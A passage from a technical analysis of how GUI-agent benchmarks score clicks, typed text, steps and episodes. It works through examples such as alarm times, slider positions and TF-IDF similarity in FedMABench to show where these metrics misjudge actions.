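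Other results in the same paper suggest that the benefit levels off. UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored about ten points higher than UI-TARS-1.5-7B on grounding, but its task completion rate was only 2.3 points higher. On 248 harder tasks that involved several apps, GPT-4o completed 3.68% alone, 4.31% when UGround located the click targets, and 8.78% when UI-TARS-1.5-7B did, although the two grounding models had nearly equal grounding scores. The gap between those two results is about 11 tasks, so it may be partly due to chance, but grounding scores alone would not have predicted it.

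In the GoClick experiments, GPT-4o described its target in words and GoClick located it. On AndroidControl, click accuracy rose from 14.0% to 53.3%, and step success rose from 19.5% to 42.5%. By the weighted average above, better clicks alone should raise step success by 0.556 × 39.3, or about 21.9 points, which is most of the 23.0-point gain. The experiments used recorded screens, so the gain is in matched steps, not finished tasks.

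Even with GoClick, almost half of the clicks missed. GoClick finds around four in five targets on ScreenSpot, so many of these misses probably happened because GPT-4o described the wrong element.

The same arithmetic doesn't account for the results on the phone tasks in GUIAct, another set of recordings. With GoClick locating elements from a description of their function, step success rose from 28.1% to 34.2% but click accuracy stayed at 28.8%, so more accurate clicking can't explain the gain. Asking GPT-4o to describe its target may have led it to choose better actions on other steps, or the two set-ups may have differed in how the outputs were read. A higher step score after adding a grounding model therefore doesn't prove that grounding caused the increase.

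### When hitting the control is not enough

Clicking anywhere inside a button's box has the same effect, but the effect of dragging a slider depends on where the agent releases it. Suppose a volume slider runs from x = 140 to x = 940, so each percentage point takes up 8 pixels, and the user wants the volume at 70%. The agent has to release the slider at x = 700. If the evaluator checks only whether the point falls in the slider's box, a release at any volume counts as a hit. The 14% diagonal rule is hardly better, since it accepts every volume from 24% upwards.

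*FineState-Bench* (2025) treats such controls as having an exact value. The agent must find a particular control and bring its value, $s(c^*)$, to a target value, $s_{\text{goal}}$. A later paper, *FineState-Bench* (2026), divides the task into two predictions from one screenshot. One point locates the control in its current state, and the other marks where the agent must act to produce the requested state. For a drag, the point that matters is where the agent lets go, because that determines the final value.

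For the volume slider, the first point could be anywhere on the control, but the second has to be at or very near x = 700. Scoring them separately shows whether an agent failed to find the slider or found it and chose the wrong setting. This requires more data, since someone has to mark both the control and the place that produces the requested state.

An on/off switch has only one place to press, but the agent must also leave it alone when no click is needed. Wu and colleagues also tested the general-purpose models GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their switch benchmark, where half the cases call for a click. In those cases, the models attempted a click almost every time but hit the switch only about 20% of the time. Each model got fewer than 40% of all cases fully right.

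Qwen-2-VL-72B did better, at 66.42%. But it was one of the two models that had labelled the switches, so it was tested partly against its own judgements, and its score may be too high. Prompting agents to pay attention to the switch's current setting did not fundamentally improve their performance.

More accurate clicking can make an agent more harmful when some switches are already set correctly. If half of them are, an agent that always clicks and hits the switch 20% of the time gets 10% of all cases right and wrongly flips 20% of the switches that were already correct. If it still always clicked but never missed, it would score 50% and wrongly flip every switch that was already correct.

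## Scoring text arguments, steps and recorded episodes

Typed text needs its own scoring rule because some differences matter and others don't. Adding a full stop to "Boston to Paris" is harmless, but swapping the cities reverses the trip. App names and copied passages raise the same problem. The evaluator judges the type, position and text, combines the results into a verdict on each step, and then combines the steps into a score for an episode or a whole test.

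### Four ways to compare texts

Exact match accepts a text only if it is identical to the reference, although an evaluator may choose to ignore capitals and stray spaces.

Token F1 gives credit for shared tokens, which are usually words. If the agent's text has $m$ tokens, the reference has $n$ and they share $c$, then precision is $c/m$, recall is $c/n$, and the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

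The character F-score (chrF) applies the same idea to short runs of characters. The runs of two characters in "7:00", for example, are "7:", ":0" and "00". The evaluator calculates precision and recall for runs of one character, two characters and so on, averages each over the lengths, and puts the averages $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{R}$ into the F1 formula:

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}}$$

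Normalised edit similarity starts from $d(a,b)$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns text $a$ into text $b$. It divides this by the length of the longer text:

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

The table compares the four measures on an alarm time and on the note about Boston and Paris. Here token F1 splits texts at spaces, and chrF ignores spaces and compares runs of one to three characters.

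| Reference | Agent's text | Meaning | Exact match | Token F1 | chrF | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 AM | 7:00AM | Same | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 7:00 AM | 7 AM | Same | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 7:00 AM | 7:00 PM | Different | 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Boston to Paris | Paris to Boston | Different | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Exact match rejects all four texts, including the two harmless ones. But no cut-off on any of the other measures would accept both harmless versions of the time and reject "7:00 PM". Token F1 gives "7:00AM" a zero because, without the space, it is a single word that matches nothing in the reference. It gives the reversed note a perfect score because it ignores word order. Edit similarity penalises the reversed note but hardly penalises "7:00 PM", which differs from the correct time by one letter.

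The score also depends on chrF's settings. With runs of up to six characters, the chrF for "7:00 PM" falls from 0.64 to 0.38, which would put it below a 0.5 cut-off. An evaluator who knows that a field holds a time can avoid the problem by converting both texts to one format, such as 24-hour time (07:00 and 19:00), and requiring an exact match.

### The cut-offs in use

*GUI-CIDER* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching agents how interfaces work, counts typed text as correct if its F1 is above 0.5. All other arguments except positions must match exactly. *ReachAgent* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a phone agent, sets the threshold for typed text at 0.8 and requires an exact match for the rest of the text in an action, including the name of the element the agent clicks.

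In *FedGUI*, Wang and colleagues apply a cut-off of 0.5 to a score that combines token F1 with character overlap. They use it for app names and copied text as well as typed text. They included character overlap to support several languages. This makes sense for a language such as Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words. They don't give the formula for combining the two parts.

These rules give different results for "7:00 PM". Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it just fails the *GUI-CIDER* rule. It would pass if the script split the time at the colon, because two of the three tokens would then match. It passes the *FedGUI* rule if the mixed score is a weighted average of the two parts, whatever the weights, because five of its six characters other than the space match.

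The same error lowers the score less in a longer text. If the agent gets one word wrong in a text of $n$ words, the F1 is $(n-1)/n$. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore allows one wrong word in any text of three words or more, and a cut-off of 0.8 allows one in any text of six or more. An agent that types "Dinner with Anna on Friday at 7:00 PM" instead of "7:00 AM" scores 0.875 and passes all three rules.

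A stricter cut-off also rejects more good answers. In a flight search box, "Boston Paris" might work as well as "Boston to Paris", but its F1 is exactly 0.8, so it fails the *ReachAgent* rule.

App names show the same trade-off. An exact-match rule rejects "Chrome" when the reference is "Google Chrome", although both names probably open the same browser. A mixed score accepts "Chrome", but it can also accept "Google Meet" for "Google Maps". The last two share one of their two words and 8 of their 11 characters, so any weighted average of those two fractions is above 0.5.

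Changing the text rule may barely change the average score over all steps, since most steps involve no text. In the notes task, only one step out of five involves typing. But that step determines the note's content, so a lenient rule can miss an error that makes the task fail.

### Older scores with partial credit

Some earlier benchmarks reported text similarity directly, without a pass mark. *Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites, introduced a score called operation F1. For a click, the score is 1 if the agent chose to click and 0 otherwise. For typing or choosing from a menu, it also gives partial credit when only some of the words match.

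Later papers describe the calculation differently. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) describes it as covering both the action and its text. "TYPE 7:00 PM" would then share two of its three tokens with "TYPE 7:00 AM" and score 0.67. *Ponder & Press* (2024), a paper on an agent that works from screenshots, describes the typing score as a comparison of the text alone, so the same pair would score 0.5.

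Under either description, the score is a poor guide to whether an agent chose the right action. As *Ponder & Press* points out, labelling every action on Mind2Web as a click gives an operation F1 above 80%, because clicks are so common. Mind2Web's original results show a related problem. These are the scores for three sizes of the language model Flan-T5 on websites that were absent from its training data, in per cent:

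| Model | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Base | 32.1 | 67.6 | 29.5 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 39.2 | 67.1 | 35.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 42.0 | 65.2 | 38.9 |

Operation F1 ranks the three models in the reverse order of step success. The larger models were better at finding the right element, which operation F1 doesn't measure.

WebLINX, a benchmark in which a person directs a web agent through a conversation, accounted for the action type differently. As *From Context to Action* (Tiwary, Dongre and colleagues, 2024) restates the scoring rule, the evaluator first checks whether the agent's intent matches the reference, which is similar to checking the action type. It scores the match as 1 or 0, then multiplies that by the chrF of the text. An agent that types the right words when it should have sent them as a chat message therefore scores 0.

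The overall WebLINX score averages these credits over all turns. At the chrF setting used above, a score of 0.64 could come from a useful agent that gets 64% of its typing steps exactly right, or from one that types PM instead of AM every time and so never sets the right alarm.

Later evaluations mostly replaced partial credit with a yes-or-no verdict on each step. *Ponder & Press* argues that this should always be the main measure, because it requires both the right element and the right action. Text similarity still affects the verdict through the cut-off, but a nearly right text no longer adds a fraction of a point. (Some evaluators went the other way and compared the whole action string as text, including its coordinates.)

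### From arguments to a step success rate

A step succeeds if the action type and all its arguments are right. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the type is right at step $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if every argument passes its test. For an action with no arguments, $a_i = 1$. Over $N$ steps,

$$\text{step success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i a_i$$

Since $a_i$ is never more than 1, $t_i a_i \le t_i$ at every step. Adding up the steps and dividing by $N$ gives

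$$\text{step success rate} \le \text{type accuracy}$$

Dividing the step success rate by type accuracy gives the share of steps with the right action type that also had the right arguments. In *GUI-CIDER*, the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B started with a type accuracy of 74.92% and a step success rate of 51.82% on AndroidControl, so its arguments were right on 69% of the steps where it chose the right type. Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded actions raised type accuracy to 85.07% and step success to 68.75%. That share rose to 81%, so the training improved the model's arguments as well as its choice of action.

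A step's success depends on the tolerance of each test it must pass. *GUI-CIDER* allows position errors of up to 14% and accepts typed text with an F1 just over 0.5. Stricter rules would lower the step success rate for the same outputs without changing type accuracy.

### Checking a published table

Step success rate can't exceed type accuracy if both scores come from the same agent and the same steps, are averaged in the same way, and success requires the right action type. If it is higher, there is an error or the two scores aren't comparable. The GUI-R1 script breaks two of these conditions, because it doesn't check the action's name for step success and leaves some steps out.

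In *FedGUI*, Wang and colleagues count a step as successful only if its action type is right, so the step success rate should not exceed type accuracy. However, the main results table reports a type accuracy of 48.41% and a step success rate of 59.89% on AndroidControl for the "Central" model, which was trained on data pooled from all platforms.

The same row has results for two other datasets and an average over all three, so it is possible to work out what the AndroidControl figures should have been. For step success, the average is 49.32% and the other two results are 48.73% and 54.91%:

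$$3 \times 49.32 - 48.73 - 54.91 = 44.32$$

Repeating this for the other two measures gives:

| AndroidControl, "Central" row | Type accuracy | Grounding accuracy | Step success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 48.41 | 45.47 | 59.89 |
| Implied by the averages | 74.82 | 37.29 | 44.32 |

The implied figures satisfy the inequality, and another table in the paper gives the model's step success as 44.31%, so the three printed figures are probably misprints. The model trained only on phone data had a step success rate of 40.21%, so pooling the data appears to add about 20 points with the printed figure but only about 4 with the implied one.

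The table with the 44.31% figure is also inconsistent with the main table. It gives a model trained on an even mixture of data a success rate of 69.85% on web tasks, but the main table puts that model's type accuracy on the same tasks at only 64.13%. The main table lists 69.85% as the model's type accuracy on desktop tasks, so someone may have copied the wrong column. The main table's web success rate for this model, 43.84%, fits the averages in both tables.

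The check catches only errors that push the reported step success above type accuracy. It would have missed, for example, a table that gave the pooled model's step success as 54.32% instead of 44.32%.

### Averaging over steps or episodes

An evaluator can calculate the share of steps that succeeded across the whole test, or calculate it for each episode and average the results. The first method weights all steps equally, while the second weights all episodes equally, so a step in a short episode counts for more than a step in a long one.

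Suppose a test consists of the five-step notes task and a fifteen-step shopping task:

| | Notes task | Shopping task | Average over steps | Average over episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 11/20 = 55% | (100% + 40%)/2 = 70% |
| Agent B | 2 of 5 | 12 of 15 | 14/20 = 70% | (40% + 80%)/2 = 60% |

Agent B is ahead by 15 points when the evaluator pools the steps, and Agent A is ahead by 10 when the evaluator averages the episodes. Averaging over episodes suits someone who cares about each task equally. Pooling the steps better shows how often the agent makes a mistake, but a few very long tasks can dominate the result.

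Mind2Web averages its step scores by task, and *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* follows the same method. The overall WebLINX score, as Tiwary and colleagues describe it, pools all turns. If a paper reports only "step success rate", the reader can't tell which average it used.

### Whole recorded episodes

Offline episode accuracy is the share of recorded episodes in which the agent got every step right. If $s_{e,i}$ is 1 when step $i$ of episode $e$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for $M$ episodes of lengths $n_1, \dots, n_M$,

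$$\text{offline episode accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{n_e} s_{e,i}$$

The product is 0 if any step fails. In the example above, Agent A has an offline episode accuracy of 50%, and Agent B has 0%.

*Mind2Web* calls this score "success rate", *GUI-CIDER* calls it "task success rate", and *ReachAgent* calls it "task-level accuracy". All three calculate it offline, so a single valid action that differs from the recording fails the whole episode.

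*AgentBench* (2023), a set of tests for language models acting as agents, includes Mind2Web and uses step success as the main measure for it. At the time, even the best models got every step right in fewer than 10% of the tasks, which made the models hard to compare on whole-task success.

Scores this low are partly a matter of arithmetic. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of success at each of $n$ steps, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, the chance of a perfect episode is $p^n$. For an agent that gets 90% of steps right, over ten steps,

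$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Raising step success to 95% would bring episode success to about 60%, and 99% would bring it to about 90%. A gain of a few points per step can therefore greatly increase episode success, especially in long episodes.

### When the estimate fails

The 35% figure depends on how the errors are spread across episodes. Ten episodes of ten steps each, with ten errors in total, have a step success of 90%. If all the errors are in one episode, episode accuracy is also 90%, but if each episode has one error, it is 0%.

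Less extreme patterns also move the estimate a long way. All the agents in this table get 90% of steps right on tasks that average ten steps:

| Pattern | Expected episode accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 90% chance of success | 35% |
| Half the episodes are easy (99% per step) and half are hard (81% per step) | 51% |
| Half the episodes have 2 steps and half have 18, with 90% per step | 48% |
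| Every episode has nine easy steps (99%) and one very hard step (9%) | 8% |

Errors often cluster because an agent that doesn't understand an app is likely to make several mistakes in it, which leaves more of the other episodes free of errors. Unequal episode lengths also raise the share of error-free episodes, because short episodes gain more than long ones lose. But if nearly every task contains one difficult step, most episodes will contain an error even though average step accuracy is still high.

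Some published results are higher than the estimate and others are lower. The table uses each dataset's average task length, which may differ slightly from the average in the test. For ReachAgent, it uses the position score after the first stage of training.

| Model and dataset | Average steps | Step score | Estimated episode accuracy | Reported episode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, AndroidControl | 5.5 | 68.75% | 12.7% | 28.43% |
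| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, GUI Odyssey | 15.3 | 73.46% | 0.9% | 3.86% |
| Flan-T5 XL, Mind2Web (familiar websites) | 7.3 | 52.0% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| ReachAgent, its own phone dataset | 4.8 | 83.34% | 41.7% | 37.82% |

The first three models completed two to six times as many episodes as estimated, probably because their errors clustered in certain episodes and episodes varied in length. ReachAgent completed slightly fewer than estimated, which could happen if its errors were spread more evenly, with many episodes failing on a single difficult step.

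Episode accuracy still depends heavily on task length. Qwen3-VL-4B got a higher share of steps right on GUI Odyssey than on AndroidControl, but its episode accuracy there was only about one seventh as high. Comparing episode accuracy between datasets is therefore a poor way to judge an agent unless the tasks are of similar length.

A model can get more episodes right without getting more steps right if its errors fall in fewer episodes. *ReachAgent* first trained its agent on recorded actions, then used reinforcement learning to favour short routes that complete the task. The second stage lowered step accuracy for positions from 83.34% to 83.32%, or about three steps out of 12,922, but raised episode accuracy for positions from 37.82% to 38.75%, or about 25 episodes out of 2,689.

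Mind2Web has a larger reversal, but on fewer episodes. On familiar websites, Flan-T5 XL had higher step success than Flan-T5 Large (52.0% against 50.3%) but lower episode accuracy (5.2% against 7.1%). The test had 252 tasks, so XL completed 13 episodes perfectly and Large completed 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

Small counts like these are common when episode accuracy is low. In *GUI-CIDER*, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on written explanations of interfaces before the usual fine-tuning, which raised its episode accuracy on AITZ from 4.94% to 5.14%. Their AITZ percentages all fit a test of 506 episodes, so the model completed only one more episode, 26 instead of 25. Step success on the same test rose from 60.43% to 61.87%, or about 68 steps out of 4,723, which is better evidence of a real gain.

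## Why TF-IDF similarity misjudges actions

Because a GUI agent writes its action as a line of text, an evaluator can compare the whole line with the reference instead of testing type, position and text separately. *FedMABench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scores phone agents this way. Like its successor, FedGUI, it compares ways of training agents across many users' devices. A step counts as correct if the agent's response matches the reference action by TF-IDF similarity, which measures how much the words of two texts overlap and gives rare words more weight. An episode counts as correct if all its steps are correct.

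*FedMABench* gives no cut-off for a match, but *FedMobileAgent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same lead authors, accepts a response if its similarity to the reference is above 0.9. *FedMABench* probably kept this rule. A preprint of it describes some of its evaluation sets as consistent with those in *FedMobileAgent*, and both papers report the same twelve figures, to two decimal places, in two rows of results on Android in the Wild.

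### How the score works

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The term frequency, $\text{tf}(t,d)$, is the number of times a term $t$, usually a word, occurs in a text $d$. The inverse document frequency is higher for terms that occur in fewer texts. If a collection has $n$ texts and $\text{df}(t)$ of them contain the term, a common formula is

$$\text{idf}(t) = 1 + \ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)}$$

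The weight of a term in a text is the product of the two, $w_{t,d} = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \text{idf}(t)$. Each text becomes a list of weights, and the similarity of texts $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t w_{t,a}\,w_{t,b}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,a}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,b}^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the texts contain the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

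Neither paper names its software or the collection that supplied the weights. The calculations below use the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and treat the reference and the response as the whole collection. These settings ignore capitalization, punctuation, and one-character words and numbers.

FedMABench's prompt gives the agent nine set phrases for its actions. To press a labelled button, the agent writes *Click on button with the text "Save"*. Suppose this is the reference and the agent presses "Delete" instead. The two lines share six words, and each has one word of its own. A word in both lines has an idf of $1 + \ln(3/3) = 1$, and a word in only one has an idf of $1 + \ln(3/2) \approx 1.405$, which is about 1.975 when squared. The similarity is therefore

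$$\frac{6}{6 + 1.975} \approx 0.75$$

### Five comparisons

The table repeats the calculation for other actions, using the same set phrases. The coordinates are positions on the 1080-by-2400-pixel screen from the notes task.

| Reference | Response | Should it pass? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on button with the text "Save" | Click on button with the text "Delete" | No | 0.75 |
| Click on the location (540, 390) | Click on the location (541, 391) | Yes | 0.50 |
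| Click on the location (540, 390) | Click on the location (540, 2300) | No | 0.72 |
| Type text: "Boston to Paris" | Type text: "Paris to Boston" | No | 1.00 |
| Go back to the previous page | Click on button with the text "Back" | Usually | 0.18 |

The two actions that should pass have the lowest scores. A tap about 1.4 pixels from the reference point scores 0.50, while a tap 1,910 pixels away, near the bottom of the screen, scores 0.72.

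No cut-off can judge both taps correctly, because it would have to be at most 0.50 to accept the near tap and above 0.72 to reject the far one.

The "Back" button scores low partly because the action is compared with a single reference, a problem not limited to TF-IDF. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, warns that its step score may also reject a system back action when the person used a button in the app. But TF-IDF ranks this often harmless substitution far below pressing "Delete" instead of "Save".

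### Where the errors come from

If no word occurs twice in the same line, the similarity depends on just three counts. Let $s$ be the number of words the lines share, $a$ the number that occur only in the reference, and $b$ the number that occur only in the response:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{(s + 1.975a)(s + 1.975b)}}$$

The formula ignores each word's role in the action. If the agent names the right button but writes "Tap" instead of "Click", each line has one word the other lacks and the score is 0.75, the same as for pressing the wrong button, "Delete". If it writes "Long press" instead of "Click", which is a different type of action, the score is 0.67, still higher than for the near tap.

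TF-IDF treats numbers as words, so it ignores the distance between them. The near tap changes both coordinates and shares four words with the reference. The far tap keeps 540 and shares five, so it scores higher. An agent that misses by one pixel on each axis would score better if it got one coordinate exactly right and the other completely wrong.

TF-IDF also ignores word order, so it can't distinguish the trip to Paris from the same trip in reverse. It also treats (540, 2300) and (2300, 540) as identical, although the second point is off the right-hand edge of the screen.

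The set phrases also raise the score, since the words they contribute match whenever the agent chooses the same type of action. Longer phrases raise it more. Each row below has one wrong word or number, but the scores range from 0.34 to 0.75:

| Reference and response | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll up / Scroll down | 1 | 0.34 |
| Check status: successful / Check status: infeasible | 2 | 0.50 |
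| Open App: Google Maps / Open App: Google Meet | 3 | 0.60 |
| Click on the location, with one coordinate wrong | 5 | 0.72 |
| Click on button "Save" / Click on button "Delete" | 6 | 0.75 |

Declaring an impossible task successful gets exactly the same score as missing the reference point by a pixel in each direction.

### What happens at a cut-off of 0.9

The cut-off in *FedMobileAgent* is high enough to reject most of these mistakes. Only "Paris to Boston" passes among the five responses in the first table. The rule nearly requires the same set of words, so it correctly rejects the "Delete" button and the far tap, but it also rejects the near tap.

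For a button without a caption, the agent effectively has to name the exact pixel that the person in the recording touched. Even one wrong coordinate lowers the similarity to 0.72. A tap anywhere else on a 96-by-96-pixel icon fails, although it would have had the same effect.

Correct actions can also fail because of their wording. An agent that writes *Click the button with the text "Save"*, replacing "on" with "the", scores 0.83. One that gives the correct coordinates of the Save button instead of its caption scores about 0.30. Adding ten new words of explanation to the exact reference phrase lowers the similarity to 0.51.

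This matters when comparing trained and untrained models. On AndroidControl with high-level instructions, FedMABench's base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, got 27.24% of steps right before training and 55.59% after training on pooled data. Training teaches the model the set phrases as well as which action to choose, so some of the gain may come from better formatting, as it probably did for GUI-R1.

Some wrong actions still pass, especially when the text is long. If the reference is *Type text: "I will not be coming to dinner on Friday"* and the agent leaves out "not", the two lines share nine words and their similarity is 0.91. Replacing a word lowers the similarity more than leaving one out, but an action with a replaced word also passes once the lines share 18 other words.

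TF-IDF similarity can also miss errors when captions are very short. scikit-learn's default settings drop single characters, so clicking a button marked "6" and clicking one marked "7" produce the same list of words and a similarity of 1.00. On a keypad or clock face, a click on the wrong single-digit button would count as correct. Clock is one of the five most frequently used apps in FedMABench, so this could affect a noticeable number of steps if the script uses those settings and the recordings contain such captions.

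### Taking the weights from a larger collection

An evaluator could calculate the idf weights from all the reference actions instead of from each pair. Words in the set phrases would then count for less because they are common, and words such as "Save" would count for more.

Suppose the collection has 1,000 actions: 500 clicks on named buttons, 100 clicks on locations, 100 typed texts and 300 other actions that share no words with these. "Save" and "Delete" each occur in ten actions, and each coordinate occurs in one. Scikit-learn ignores any word in a response that isn't in the collection, such as "tap".

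| Response | Weights from the pair | Weights from 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete" instead of "Save" | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| "Tap" instead of "Click", right button | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Near tap, (541, 391) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Far tap, (540, 2300) | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| "Paris to Boston" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is an improvement for named buttons. A cut-off of 0.9 would now accept "Tap" and reject "Delete", which no cut-off could do with weights from the pair. But the gap between the far tap and the near one roughly doubles, because coordinates are rare and sharing one now counts for more.

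Other collections would give different figures. Let $W$ be the sum of the squared weights of the four words in the set phrase, and let $v_{540}$ be the squared weight of the number 540, and so on. The far tap scores higher than the near one if

$$(W+v_{540})^2(W+v_{541}+v_{391}) > W^2(W+v_{540}+v_{2300})$$

Multiplying out shows that this holds whenever $v_{2300} \le v_{540}+v_{541}+v_{391}$. The order can reverse only if 2300 is much rarer than the other numbers, and that rarity is unrelated to where the taps landed.

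Swapping the reference tap's coordinates proves that no choice of TF-IDF weights can fix the problem. The swapped tap, at (390, 540), is about 212 pixels from the reference point, but its line contains the same words, so its similarity is always 1.00. Any cut-off that accepts the near tap must accept this one too.

### BLEU, ROUGE and sentence embeddings

Other text measures avoid some of these faults. BLEU, developed for machine translation, compares runs of one to four words. ROUGE-L, developed for summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. The table shows both scores for the same five pairs, counting words and numbers but ignoring punctuation. BLEU is unsmoothed here, so a pair scores zero unless at least one run of each length matches.

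| Response | Should it pass? | TF-IDF | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete" instead of "Save" | No | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Near tap | Yes | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Far tap | No | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| "Paris to Boston" | No | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| "Back" button instead of going back | Usually | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Both measures penalise the reversed cities, but they still score the far tap above the near one. Character-level edit similarity also scores the far tap slightly higher. Changing (540, 390) to either the near tap's (541, 391) or the far tap's (540, 2300) takes two single-character edits, but the far tap gets the higher score because its line is one character longer.

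A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector meant to represent its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity even if they use different words. Using one would probably help with "Tap" and "Click", and perhaps with the "Back" button. The model is less likely to separate "Boston to Paris" from "Paris to Boston" reliably, because both are about the same subject and use the same words.

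Even a perfect measure of meaning could misjudge a tap, because the tap's effect depends on the screen. Suppose the reference tap is at (540, 390) and the response taps (680, 390). On the list of notes, the response hits the neighbouring icon and should fail. On another screen, both points might lie in the same wide row, and the response should pass. Both cases have the same reference text and response text, so any score based only on the text must get one case wrong.

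In *FedMobileAgent*, Wang and colleagues also used text measures on instructions, which suit them better. They had AI models write instructions for recorded tasks and compared these with the human-written originals. For instructions from Qwen2-VL-7B, the scores out of 100 were 26.90 for TF-IDF, 37.51 for ROUGE and 10.60 for BLEU. (They used Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, only to measure how varied the instructions were.)

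Despite this low similarity, the generated instructions were nearly as useful for training as the human ones. With 1,000 episodes, an agent trained on the generated instructions got 52.94% of high-level steps right, against 54.31% for one trained on the human instructions. The gap was larger with low-level instructions, at 70.52% against 76.89%. Even ordinary sentences can serve the same purpose without sharing many words.

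### The case for TF-IDF

A whole-line comparison takes only a few lines of code and needs no boxes around the targets or separate rules for each type of action. It also ignores differences in capitals and punctuation that would make an exact comparison fail.

FedMABench removes part of the coordinate problem by having the agent name a button by its caption and give coordinates only if there is no text. Any tap on a captioned button then gets the same description. In the earlier example of a saved note that fills a wide row, two taps 440 pixels apart would match because both would carry the note's title, whereas a distance threshold would fail the second tap.

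How much this helps depends on the share of clicks whose text names a button, which neither paper reports. The caption may also fail to identify the target. A shopping app can show an "Add to cart" button beside every product, so an agent that presses the wrong one can still produce text identical to the reference.

In their tests on Android in the Wild, Wang and colleagues left out clicks that matched no element on the screen, calling them "too easy to predict". That description is odd, since a cut-off of 0.9 should make coordinates very hard to match. Perhaps their script wrote these clicks without usable coordinates, which would make them all look alike. Whatever the reason, the results give little evidence of how well the agents found unlabelled icons.

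FedMABench is mainly meant to compare training methods. Its agents mostly share a base model and learn the same phrases, so some scoring errors should affect all of them about equally. Large differences between methods are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

When methods have similar scores, a handful of misjudged clicks could change their order. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared six standard methods of federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and a server combines the resulting models. The methods' average step accuracies ranged from 40.95% to 41.77%, a gap of about five of the 635 test steps.

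### Steps and episodes in FedMABench

In FedMABench's results on AndroidControl, step accuracy and episode accuracy rank some models in opposite order. The models in this table were trained on up to 1,000 episodes. "Centralised" means training on the pooled data, "federated" means averaging models from different devices, and "one device" means training on a single device's share. All figures are percentages.

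| Training | High-level step accuracy | Low-level step accuracy | Low-level episode accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.24 | 52.13 | 6 |
| One device | 37.64 | 70.87 | 20 |
| Federated | 50.87 | 78.90 | 33 |
| Centralised | 55.59 | 80.47 | 27 |

With low-level instructions, centralised training scores 1.57 points higher than federated training on steps but six points lower on episodes. Wang and colleagues conclude from the step scores that federated training still falls short.

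The percentages fit a test of 635 steps in 100 episodes. The centralised model got 511 steps right and the federated model 501, so they made 124 and 134 errors. The federated model made more errors but failed fewer episodes, 67 compared with 73, because its errors were more concentrated, averaging two per failed episode rather than 1.7. With so few episodes, the differences of six episodes and ten steps could both easily be chance.

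The reversal is not evidence against TF-IDF, because both scores use the same step judgments. But errors in those judgments lower episode accuracy more than step accuracy. Suppose one in twenty of the 635 steps, or about 32, is a click on an unlabelled icon. If these clicks fall in 32 different episodes and the agent never hits the exact reference pixel, at most 68 episodes can be marked correct, however well the agent operates the phone.

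Results by action type are also hard to interpret. *FedMobileAgent* reports particularly high accuracy for typing and extremely low accuracy for going back or returning to the home screen, and suggests that the navigation actions were too rare in the training data. That may be right, but in some of the failures the agent may have pressed a "Back" button on the screen and received a similarity of 0.18.

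### The change to separate scores

In *FedGUI*, Wang and colleagues replaced TF-IDF similarity with action type accuracy, grounding accuracy and step success rate. A table comparing the two benchmarks lists the change but doesn't explain it. Unlike a single similarity score, the new scores can show whether an agent chose the wrong type of action or missed its target.

On unlabelled icons, a TF-IDF cut-off of 0.9 rejects correct taps, while FedGUI's newer distance threshold can accept taps on the wrong icon. Like TF-IDF, FedGUI's rule for typed text ignores word order, so it still accepts "Paris to Boston" when the correct text is "Boston to Paris".

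The published scores don't show how much the change of metric mattered. FedMABench's centralised model got 55.59% of high-level steps right on AndroidControl. *FedGUI* reports 44.31%, 48.10% and 55.08% for three centralised models trained on different mixtures of data. The training data alone moved the score by almost 11 points under the same metric, so comparing the two papers can't isolate the effect of TF-IDF.

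Other researchers keep a similarity score but apply it to the parts of an action. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses such a score as a training reward. It first separates the action type from its arguments and converts both actions to the same format. For a click at distance $d$ from the reference point, the argument score is

$$\phi = e^{-d/\tau}$$

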